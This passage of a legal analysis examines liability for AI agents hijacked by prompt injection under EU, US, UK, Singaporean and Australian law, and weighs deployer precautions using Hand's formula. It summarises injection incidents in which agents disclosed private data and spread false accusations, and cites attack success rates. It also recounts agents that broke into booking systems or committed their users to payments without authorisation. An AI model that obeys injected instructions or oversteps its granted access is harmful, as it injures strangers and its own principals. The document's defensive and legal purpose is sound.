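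The proposal also does not cover deployers. A shop or a private user did not choose the model's architecture, so the argument from opacity does not apply to them directly. But deployers do choose to leave the agent unattended, and one could argue by analogy that they should not benefit from nobody having watched it. That argument would support a duty only for harm that a person watching would probably have noticed and stopped. The restriction to personal injury matters more in practice. None of the harms in *Agents of Chaos* or Project Vend was a bodily injury, so even if courts extended Abungu's rule to deployers, it would not have helped the person Ash accused or the people whose emails Ash disclosed.

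## What the law now asks of those who deploy agents

As of December 2026, the main AI statutes do not expressly require deployers to keep outsiders from taking over their agents. Legislators wrote most AI statutes to address other dangers, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. An injured stranger therefore usually has to rely on negligence law. Older rules on the security of personal data and computer networks come closest to imposing a duty of prevention, but they protect only some of the people a hijacked agent can harm.

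### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It divides duties among developers of general-purpose models, providers of finished AI systems, and deployers. It defines deployers as people, companies and public bodies that use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home to sort private email therefore has no deployer's duties under the Act, however much damage an outsider could do through that inbox.

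Most of a deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI intended for use in one of eight sensitive areas. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. An agent that screens job applicants is normally high-risk, but one that answers customers' emails, orders stock or writes code usually is not.

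General-purpose agents are hard to classify by risk because the test depends on intended use, and the same agent can book a flight or rank job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if those documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

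Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to take technical and organisational measures to use the system in line with its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs. Other articles ban manipulative uses of AI and require deployers to disclose deepfakes and emotion recognition. Gardhouse and colleagues found that these rules address misuse only indirectly and do not require deployers to anticipate or mitigate new malicious uses of agents, such as hijacking.

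Under Article 15(5), the provider must ensure that a high-risk system can resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Suppose a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and an AI recruitment agent follows it and emails the applicant the other candidates' files. The provider may have breached Article 15, but the deployer has probably complied with Article 26 if it followed the provider's instructions for use, oversaw and monitored the system and kept the logs, even if it gave the agent far more access than the task needed.

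A provider can impose a security duty on the deployer through the instructions. Providers must tell deployers what level of cybersecurity to expect and which foreseeable conditions could affect it. If the instructions for the recruitment agent prohibit sending email to outside addresses, a deployer who enables it anyway breaches Article 26. But this duty is only as strict as the instructions, and a provider that wants to sell a versatile agent has some reason to include few restrictions.

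A deployer can also become a provider by changing a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by setting a general office agent to rank job applicants. It then takes on the provider's duties, including making the system resilient to attack. The original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that the system should not be adapted for high-risk use. Some firms may take on these duties without noticing, since a one-sentence instruction can be enough to give an agent a new task.

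Gardhouse and colleagues find it worrying that the Act requires so little of deployers, who choose an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings and have perhaps the greatest ability to control it in use. But they argue that the companies that develop the underlying models have far more influence over misuse, because those companies decide which capabilities to release and what security to build in. These views are compatible, since developers can make a hijacking less likely to succeed, while the deployer's choice of permissions largely determines how much damage a successful one does.

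The Act does place detailed duties on the developers of the most advanced models, who must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the usual safeguards will catch a hijacker who works slowly. They imagine a hijacked agent that gives advice on money or health and gradually steers its user by choosing what to emphasise. Each answer would look helpful, so a filter that checks one exchange at a time would find nothing to block.

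Even the limited duties in Article 26 do not yet apply, so for now a company can run the recruitment agent without meeting them. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for high-risk systems had been due to take effect on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

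### Defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with third parties more directly, but it is aimed at manufacturers. It covers products, including software and therefore AI systems, that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. If a manufacturer fails to supply a necessary security update that is within its control, and this causes a defect, it cannot defend itself by showing that the product was safe when sold.

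The rule on joint causes matters most for hijacking. Under Article 13, the manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. At common law, by contrast, a criminal's free choice can break the chain of causation. If prompt injection makes a household agent turn on a stove and start a fire, the company that made the agent cannot reduce its liability under the directive by blaming the outsider, but it can still argue that the agent was not defective. Since nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection, courts will have to decide how much resistance to it people are entitled to expect.

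The directive mostly does not cover deployers because it makes manufacturers liable, along with makers of defective components and, in some cases, importers and other suppliers. A company that only uses an agent it has bought or rented is none of these. However, a deployer counts as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, and it can count as one if it substantially modifies someone else's product. Connecting an agent to an inbox and setting its permissions is probably not a substantial modification, but courts have not yet decided what counts as one.

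The directive also doesn't cover many typical losses from hijacking. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes, or for data used for professional purposes. The people whose emails Ash disclosed in *Agents of Chaos* would have no claim for the disclosure alone. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so somebody harmed through such software may have no manufacturer to sue.

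In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims against deployers. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a careless deployer therefore still depend on each member state's law, and the victim may have to prove what happened inside a system that only the deployer and its suppliers can examine.

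### The United States

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is the American statute most directly concerned with autonomous AI in civil lawsuits. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. "Used" is broad enough to include deployers.

AB 316 stops deployers from avoiding liability by arguing that an agent acted by itself. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, including an outsider who hijacked the agent. The statute also creates no new duty of care, so the victim of a hijacked agent must still show that the deployer should have guarded against the attack. The law therefore helps victims most when an agent goes wrong without outside interference.

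Other legislation has focused on different harms. Colorado's 2024 AI law required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would hold deployers liable mainly when they substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system. Congress has also debated duties of care for children's online safety. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, one Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care when they design features that increase minors' engagement, while the KIDS Act, which the House passed, omits that duty.

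In most states, negligence law would govern a claim against a deployer. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges who regard AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable under existing law. Claimants would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms of reasonable practice are still forming. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

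Lior also argues that courts can sometimes find fault without understanding how an AI system works internally. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Fault is harder to infer from a hijacked agent's actions, such as sending a fraudulent payment, because a skilled attacker may have defeated careful safeguards. A claimant would probably need to know what access the deployer had granted and what checks it had in place.

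### The United Kingdom's legal statement

The most detailed guide to English law is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice backs the taskforce, and senior barristers helped draft the statement. The statement covers non-deliberate harm and does not bind the courts. Its main conclusion is that judges can deal with AI by extending existing principles, without a new liability regime.

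Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the statement treats misuse by a criminal very differently from an autonomous act by the AI. On misuse, the taskforce compares AI with a knife. A knife manufacturer knows that some buyers will commit crimes, but is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. A developer or deployer of AI would similarly be unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse.

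The taskforce thinks the developer, the deployer or both would very likely be liable for a system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The outcome would depend on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and how much supervision it received or should have received.

A hijacked agent fits both descriptions. An outsider chose the false accusation that Ash emailed to its contacts, but Ash wrote and sent the messages without anyone reviewing them. The deployer's lawyers would call this misuse by a criminal, while the accused person's lawyers would call it an autonomous act that supervision should have caught. Each side would benefit from a different one of the statement's two starting points.

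The knife comparison suits a deployer less well than a manufacturer. A manufacturer gives up control of a knife by selling it, but a deployer can still restrict the agent or shut it down. A deployer is therefore more likely to fall within the exception for people who could and should have prevented the misuse, though a court would still have to decide whether the deployer had a duty to act and what reasonable care required.

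The taskforce also considered liability for creating a source of danger, the principle applied to the unattended horses in *Haynes v Harwood*. It said it was "not impossible" that a developer or another party in the supply chain could be liable for producing AI without suitable safeguards, knowing the harm misuse could do, but it expected such cases to be rare, especially for general-purpose systems. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* questions the comparison with knives because a misused AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. The firm adds that English courts have shown some willingness to hear ambitious claims of this kind. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty after selling a ship likely to end up in Bangladesh's dangerous breaking yards. The firm still expects judges to resist a duty to an indeterminate class of people.

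Professionals face stricter expectations. The taskforce considers that a professional is likely to be negligent if they put a client's confidential information into an AI system that does not keep it secure, or fail to have a person oversee the system's outputs. On that view, a solicitor who leaves an agent unattended with clients' files may be in breach even before a third party exploits it. But this duty protects clients and does little for a stranger harmed by the same agent.

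According to A&O Shearman, a court is likely to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. If an outsider tampers with the memory of a bank's chatbot and it then gives customers false advice, the customers could argue that the advice came from the bank. They would still have to prove negligence, and a disclaimer might weaken their claim.

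If a deployer's failure to keep records leaves gaps in the evidence, English courts can draw inferences in the claimant's favour. This could matter especially after a hijacking, because the agent's logs may be the only record of the outsider's instruction. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* concludes that judges are unlikely to accept "the AI did it" as an answer. English common law may therefore reach much the same result as AB 316 without a statute, and like AB 316 it still allows a deployer to argue that an outsider was at fault.

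### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials between March and May 2026 to discuss liability for agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises their conclusions and disagreements. Most thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, but that victims would struggle to prove what had gone wrong and who was at fault.

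The group tested its ideas on an invented case. A user called Alice asks her agent to book a popular class when registration opens at midnight. She has told it to ask permission before any high-impact action. The agent needs a document containing her details, but the cloud service that stores it is down for maintenance. Since Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, the agent breaks into the provider's servers. This causes further downtime and exposes the data of other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft.

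A similar incident reportedly happened in Australia in August 2026. According to Axios, a man wanted a place in a full fitness class and left the task to his agent, which allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer. Both agents harmed strangers while pursuing their own users' goals, and neither was under an outsider's control, so the legal debate they prompted is mostly about misbehaviour by agents.

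Some of the Singapore group's reasoning also applies to exploitation. Some members pointed out that a defendant generally has to foresee the type of harm but not the method, so a deployer that should expect outsiders to extract private data from its agent could be liable even if it had never heard of the method they used.

The group was less sure that anyone in the supply chain would owe Alice's victims a duty. Singapore's courts require a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, called proximity, and the cloud company had no such relationship with the firm that supplied the agent. A duty might end up being owed to the whole world. Some members replied that control could establish proximity, because those who decide where and how an agent runs ought to have its potential victims in mind. If courts accepted that argument, it would apply especially strongly to deployers.

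The group based its view of reasonable care on what each party controls. A business that deploys an agent decides which data the agent can reach, whether it can read, write or delete them, what extra safeguards it has, and when a person must approve its actions. According to IMDA's working document, deployers may err by deploying an agent for the wrong purpose, failing to monitor or test it periodically, or having poor security. The document sets a lower standard for ordinary users. The group noted that constantly watching a general-purpose agent would be a heavy burden, and suggested judging someone like Alice by the standard of a reasonable non-technical user.

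The paper discusses outsiders only briefly. It includes vulnerability to adversarial prompts among the general risks that a model's developer might have to test for, while the deployer handles risks specific to its own use. This division is sensible in principle, but it leaves open who should pay when a model passes its tests, the deployer configures it reasonably and an outsider still exploits it. The group did not agree on the similar question of who should bear losses from an agent's unforeseeable acts.

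Australian courts would probably also approach a hijacking through negligence. Under state legislation such as the Civil Liability Act 2002 in New South Wales, they would consider whether the risk was foreseeable and not insignificant, and whether a reasonable person would have taken precautions against it. The booking incident may make it harder for a later deployer to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to break into another company's system. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can be expected to direct such a break-in.

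### Duties to protect data and networks

Data-protection law already requires many deployers to guard against other people's wrongdoing. Under Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that handle personal data must adopt security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. They must normally report a serious breach to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it. These rules apply whatever the technology, so they cover an agent with access to customers' emails as well as a database.

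In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on how the duty applies when an outsider causes the harm. Hackers had broken into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published the personal data of millions of people. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it does not escape liability merely because criminals caused the damage. The court also held that victims can be owed compensation for the fear that their data will be misused.

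When an agent is hijacked, this favours the victim much more than negligence law does. If a European company ran an agent like Jarvis, which sent an unredacted email containing a Social Security number and medical details, the company would have to justify its security. The victim would not first have to prove a duty of care or overcome the argument that the outsider's choice broke the chain of causation.

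A British case gives an idea of what regulators expect. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office fined British Airways £20 million after attackers stole customers' personal and payment details. The regulator said the airline could have given users access only to the data and tools their roles required, tested its systems rigorously and protected accounts with multi-factor authentication. Limiting access would be similarly useful for an agent whose credentials open far more than its task requires.

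The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these assessments assume fairly stable operations, but it is hard to specify in advance what personal data an agent will use and why. They think the assessments work best if organisations revise them as the agent's use changes. A company that approved an agent for scheduling meetings would then have to review its assessment before giving the agent access to medical records.

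Other countries impose comparable duties. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act requires reasonable security arrangements, and Australia's Privacy Act requires the organisations it covers to take reasonable steps against unauthorised access. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, but the Federal Trade Commission treats poor data security as an unfair business practice. A federal appeals court upheld its authority to do so in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), after hackers broke into the hotel group's systems three times. In California, consumers can claim fixed sums if certain unencrypted personal information is stolen because a business failed to maintain reasonable security.

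The EU's NIS2 Directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure to manage risks to their networks, including through access control, incident handling and checks on suppliers. An agent with standing credentials on a hospital's network is one of those risks. Regulators enforce the directive, mainly to keep services running, and it does not itself give injured strangers a right to compensation.

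These laws leave considerable gaps. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so it often does not cover people who run an agent at home. It also does not protect people who are harmed without any misuse of their personal data, such as a business whose server a hijacked agent overloads or a visitor hurt by a machine that an agent has started. Deployers' duties are therefore much clearer when an outsider makes an agent disclose information than when the outsider makes it act.

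### Cases in court

No court appears to have decided a case about an agent that an outsider hijacked. Few cases about AI harms of any kind had reached the courts by July 2026, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The lawsuits Axios describes concern other matters. About a dozen allege that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, and patients have sued health insurers whose AI systems allegedly refused their claims. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The request suggests that they may investigate under existing consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

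A Singapore decision about simpler software may help resolve disputes over whether a mistake lets someone cancel a contract made by software. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to cancel the trades, arguing that B2C2 had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the software, found no knowledge of any mistake, and held the trades binding. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen the price as an obvious error.

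A deployer could try to use the same doctrine against someone who talked its agent into an absurd bargain, such as a free games console. Unlike the programmer in *Quoine*, that person is dealing with the agent directly and may know that the shop never meant to agree, in which case the deployer might be able to cancel the sale. But *Quoine* concerned programs that follow fixed rules, and IMDA's group regarded it as an open question whether the case's reasoning applies to agents.

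## What deployers can do and how much care is reasonable

Negligence law requires a deployer to take reasonable care, and data-protection law requires security appropriate to the risk. Under either, a court or regulator would want to know which precautions were available, what they cost and how much they would have helped.

### Precautions in the deployer's hands

A deployer cannot retrain the model, but it decides what the agent can access, how much the agent can spend and when it must ask for approval. Published tests mostly measure how often attacks on a model succeed, so the evidence on most of these precautions comes from incidents.

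Narrow permissions limit the damage that a hijacked agent can do. An agent that answers customers' questions needs to read one mailbox and reply to the people who write to it, but it doesn't need to delete messages or open the finance folder. Removing such permissions takes some setup time and makes the agent less versatile, and somebody has to revisit the settings whenever its job changes. After Amazon narrowed the default AgentCore role, one agent's stolen credentials no longer opened other agents' conversations or secrets. This comes close to a before-and-after comparison, though it doesn't show how many real attacks the change prevented.

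Giving the agent its own accounts and access tokens, instead of the deployer's, also helps. If an outsider steals them, the deployer can cancel them without locking itself out, and the records will show which actions were the agent's. The deployer will have a few more accounts to pay for and maintain. Tokens that expire quickly add some protection, though not against poisoned memory.

Isolation means running the agent on a separate machine, or in a sealed part of one, with restricted network access. It protects the deployer's other files and systems, but it requires extra computing and is somewhat inconvenient when the agent needs something from outside. It does little to protect strangers if the agent can still contact them. Each agent in *Agents of Chaos* had its own virtual machine, and Ash still emailed a false accusation to its contacts.

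Spending limits cap the loss from a single incident, and rate limits cap how much an agent can send or accept in a given time. Both are easy to set up, though a limit that is too low will block legitimate work on a busy day. A cap on conversation length would have ended the exchange between Ash and Flux long before its ninth day. But a limit on a payment card does not stop an agent from making promises. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed with a Swiss businessman to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When the man said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Nobody had hijacked the agent, but an outsider could have tried to obtain the same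 promise.

Requiring approval before irreversible acts would probably have caught the sponsorship. The agent prepares a payment, deletion or publication, and a person has to confirm it before it takes effect. This takes more time than the other precautions, because each request interrupts somebody and the agent waits until they answer. A task that has to happen at midnight may fail. People who see many requests may also start approving them out of habit, a risk that Yao wants researchers to test by experiment. The request also has to reach the deployer through a channel that outsiders do not control. For example, when Doug and Mira received a warning that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, they checked it by asking one of those accounts.

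Logs, alerts and a stop control help once an attack has begun. A log doesn't prevent attacks by itself, but it can serve as evidence, and an alert based on it can shorten an attack. Storage is cheap. The larger drawbacks are that someone has to spend time reading the alerts and that the people whose messages are logged lose some privacy. An alert about disk space might have saved the mail server that Doug and Mira let fill up. But an alert at night or on a weekend is useful only if someone responds or the system pauses the agent automatically.

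An effective stop control has to cancel an agent's scheduled tasks and credentials as well as close the chat window. OpenClaw restarts its agents on a schedule, and the credentials from AgentCore worked on other computers.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Anthropic and OpenAI publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports they issue with new models. Attack success rates were high until recently. In late 2025, a single strong attack got through the defences of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The benchmark came from the security firm Gray Swan, and some rival models had rates as high as 92%.

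Later models did much better. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, reports that attackers who adapted their methods succeeded in 0.41% of coding tests, against 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5, released in July, worked in any of 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, the success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

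OpenAI's models resist almost all direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model openly, but do less well against indirect ones. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, withstood 99.99% of direct attacks but failed in 8.5% of indirect tests, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust against indirect injection, so roughly one test attack in 35 succeeded. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) considers the indirect figure more important for agents that process material from strangers. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

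Both companies have since released newer models, covered in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (both November 2026), so these rates are for models slightly behind the latest.

A deployer cannot infer its own risk directly from such figures, because the tests differ in their attacks, the tools the model has and the number of attempts allowed. For Opus 5 alone, the published rates include zero in a browser, 2.0% on one Gray Swan test and, according to ctsd, 4.8% for indirect injection. The environment can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reported from the system card for Opus 4.6, the model behind Doug and Mira, that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th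 attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Deployers choose the environment, and one that needs an agent only for coding takes a large and avoidable risk by giving it access to a whole desktop.

Repeated attempts help attackers, but less than they would if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the actual figure was 63%. Some targets probably resisted however many times the attacker tried, while others failed early. A deployer can limit repeated attempts by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages, although an attacker with many email accounts can get around the block.

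These tests also leave out the plain requests that caused much of the trouble in *Agents of Chaos*.

### Defences only the provider can supply

Only the provider can train the model to resist manipulation or look for signs of an attack in the model's internal workings. These defences seem to work best in combination. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who wrote that the success rate of prompt injection falls to about zero when Opus 5's training is combined with probes that detect injection and with Auto Mode, a setting in the coding agent Claude Code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of defence, including alignment training, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring. A provider can also see attacks across many customers, so it can recognise a pattern when each customer sees only a single odd email.

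A firm that builds its own agent on a bare model may miss protections that come with the provider's finished product. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Opus 5's safety results are consistently better with the instructions that Anthropic uses in its own Claude app, and Anthropic recommends that developers who build directly on the model add comparable safeguards. Choosing a well-protected product is therefore one of the deployer's precautions, even though the deployer could not have built the protection.

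According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. If it never is, deployers will have to decide how much to spend on reducing the remaining risk.

### *United States v. Carroll Towing*

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a case about an unattended barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier with five other barges outside her. A deckhand and a harbourmaster from a tug that had come to fetch a barge from the next pier readjusted the *Anna C*'s lines carelessly, and all six barges drifted away. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull, and she sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, the employee responsible for her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and later invented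 a story to explain his absence.

The barge's owner, the Conners company, wanted compensation from the tug's side. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner's own lack of care should reduce it, and the answer is in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. Hand reasoned that an owner who would be liable to other people for leaving a barge unattended must also bear part of the damage to the barge itself. He then explained when leaving it would be careless. The owner's duty depends on three things: the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if it does (*L*, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is at fault if

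*B* < *P* × *L*

In other words, a precaution is due when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the risk grows when a storm threatens or when a harbour is crowded and people are constantly moving barges. The burden includes the bargee's loss of freedom as well as the wages, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Hand held only that, in a busy wartime harbour during the short days of January, the owner should have had someone aboard in working hours unless there was an excuse. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

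The owner recovered in full for the collision, because the tug's men would have ignored the bargee's protests even if he had been there. The owner lost a third of its damages for the sinking, because the bargee could have prevented it by calling for help. A deployer's lawyer could use the same distinction. A person watching may have made no difference if a hijacked agent emptied an account in two seconds, but could have stopped most of the accusations if the agent sent them out over a weekend.

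Hand also reviewed a century of decisions on unattended boats and found no general rule. In *The Beeko*, boys maliciously cast loose a power boat with no watchman on board, and it struck another vessel. The court found the power boat not at fault. In *The East Indian*, a bargee went ashore for breakfast and dockworkers cast off some of his lines. The court found fault because he must have known that they were likely to do so. A deployer would rely on *The Beeko*, since outsiders who exploit an agent also act maliciously. An injured stranger would reply that people try to exploit agents every day in the setting where this one operates, so the deployer, like the bargee, must have known that interference was likely.

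Custom had an uncertain role in these cases. In 1843 a judge held a schooner liable for breaking adrift in a gale with nobody aboard, although owners in that harbour customarily left their ships empty. Hand, however, thought custom might settle whether a bargee had to stay aboard overnight. Deployers have hardly had time to form customs, and the 1843 case suggests that "everyone runs agents this way" would be an incomplete defence.

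### A worked example

In this invented example, a company runs an agent that has a 4% chance of being exploited in any year. If that happens, other people lose £200,000, so the expected loss is £8,000 a year.

The company could add an approval step for £3,000 a year, which would cut the chance to 1%. This would reduce the expected loss by £6,000, to £2,000. Because that reduction is twice the cost of the step, a company that leaves it out is careless under Hand's formula.

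The company could also pay someone £60,000 to watch the agent, which would cut the chance of a hijacking further, to 0.25%. Because this would reduce the expected loss by only £1,500, from £2,000 to £500, reasonable care does not require it.

The answer changes with the size of the loss.

| Loss from one exploitation | Yearly saving from the approval step (cost £3,000) | Further yearly saving from the watcher (cost £60,000) |
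|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | £6,000 | £1,500 |
| £2 million | £60,000 | £15,000 |
| £20 million | £600,000 | £150,000 |

If the loss is a hundred times larger, at £20 million, the watcher saves £90,000 more than they cost, so the company should employ one. A watcher becomes worthwhile once the loss exceeds £8 million. The same test might require constant supervision of an agent that runs a chemical plant, though it does not for one that books meeting rooms.

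The middle row shows why a company has to apply the test to each added precaution separately. With £2 million at stake, the watcher costs £60,000 and adds only £15,000 to what the approval step already saves, so the company would do better to buy the approval step alone. The watcher seems worthwhile only as part of a package, because the two measures together cost £63,000 and save £75,000. A company that judges precautions as a package can also make the opposite mistake and reject a cheap measure because it was proposed with an expensive one.

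One precaution can also reduce the value of another. Suppose the company first narrows the agent's permissions, so that an exploitation would cost other people £50,000 instead of £200,000. The approval step then saves only £1,500 a year and is no longer worth its £3,000 cost. Narrowing permissions is often the cheapest measure, so it makes sense to start there and then see what risk is left.

All of these sums count losses to other people. If the company bears none of the £200,000 loss, the approval step costs it £3,000 and saves it nothing, so a company that cared only about its own accounts would not pay for it. Such a company would break even if it had to bear half of the loss, and would still refuse if it had to bear less. It would also refuse if it were liable in principle but victims recovered their losses less than half the time, which is quite possible when they cannot tell whose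 agent harmed them.

Real losses vary widely. Cross reports an IBM estimate that the average prompt-injection breach costs $5.89 million. Minor hijackings rarely appear in breach statistics, so the typical loss is probably much lower. But the estimate suggests that an agent with access to a company's data may belong nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Hand's formula is a test of whether one party took enough care. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi considered which party should bear the loss. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued for placing it on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, he proposed that courts leave the loss with the party best placed to weigh *B* against *P* × *L* and act on the result, rather than do the weighing themselves.

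The outsider could avoid the harm simply by leaving the agent alone. But outsiders are often impossible to find, so the practical choice is between the provider, the deployer and the victim.

A provider can spread the cost of defences across all its customers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a provider has 100,000 customers like the company above and spends £50 million a year on defences that halve the chance of exploitation, from 4% to 2%. That comes to £500 a year per customer and reduces each customer's expected losses by £4,000. No customer could buy the same improvement alone. The provider's defences also change what its customers need to do. If the approval step still stops three exploitations in four, it now saves £3,000 a year, which is exactly what it costs, so there is no longer a case for requiring it.

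The provider doesn't know whether a particular agent needs access to the finance folder, but the deployer does and can remove that access in a few minutes. A business that deploys an agent is therefore usually the party that can most easily prevent harm through permissions, spending limits and the stop control. Someone who runs an agent at home is a harder case, because they may not know these settings exist. The easiest precaution there is probably a safer default from whoever wrote the software. OpenClaw by default lets an agent reach every file on a personal computer, which leaves the job of restricting access to the people least able to do it.

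Victims can seldom do much to protect themselves. The person Ash accused, for example, could not have known that Ash existed. Some victims can take precautions, however. A supplier that receives an email from a customer's agent with new bank details could telephone to check. Other deployers can also be victims, as when Ash passed its poisoned document to another agent, and they can take precautions as easily as anyone else.

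Calabresi's approach is easiest to apply when one party can prevent the accident alone, but with agents the provider and the deployer each control part of the risk. Deployers would have little reason to narrow permissions if the law placed the whole loss on the provider, and providers would have less reason to improve their models if deployers bore it all. Customers' demand for secure models would still give providers some reason to improve them, but that demand would not reflect strangers' losses.

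### When nobody knows the probability

The obvious objection to Hand's formula is that nobody knows *P* for a new technology. The rates in system cards don't supply it, because they measure only how often attempted attacks succeed, and the yearly chance of exploitation also depends on how many people try. At GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate for indirect injection, an agent that met one such attack in a year would have about a 3% chance of being hijacked. If it met one a week, and each were an independent trial, the chance would be about 78%. Attacks are not independent, so the second figure is probably too high, but a deployer who doesn't know how many hostile documents its agent reads could face a risk anywhere between the two.

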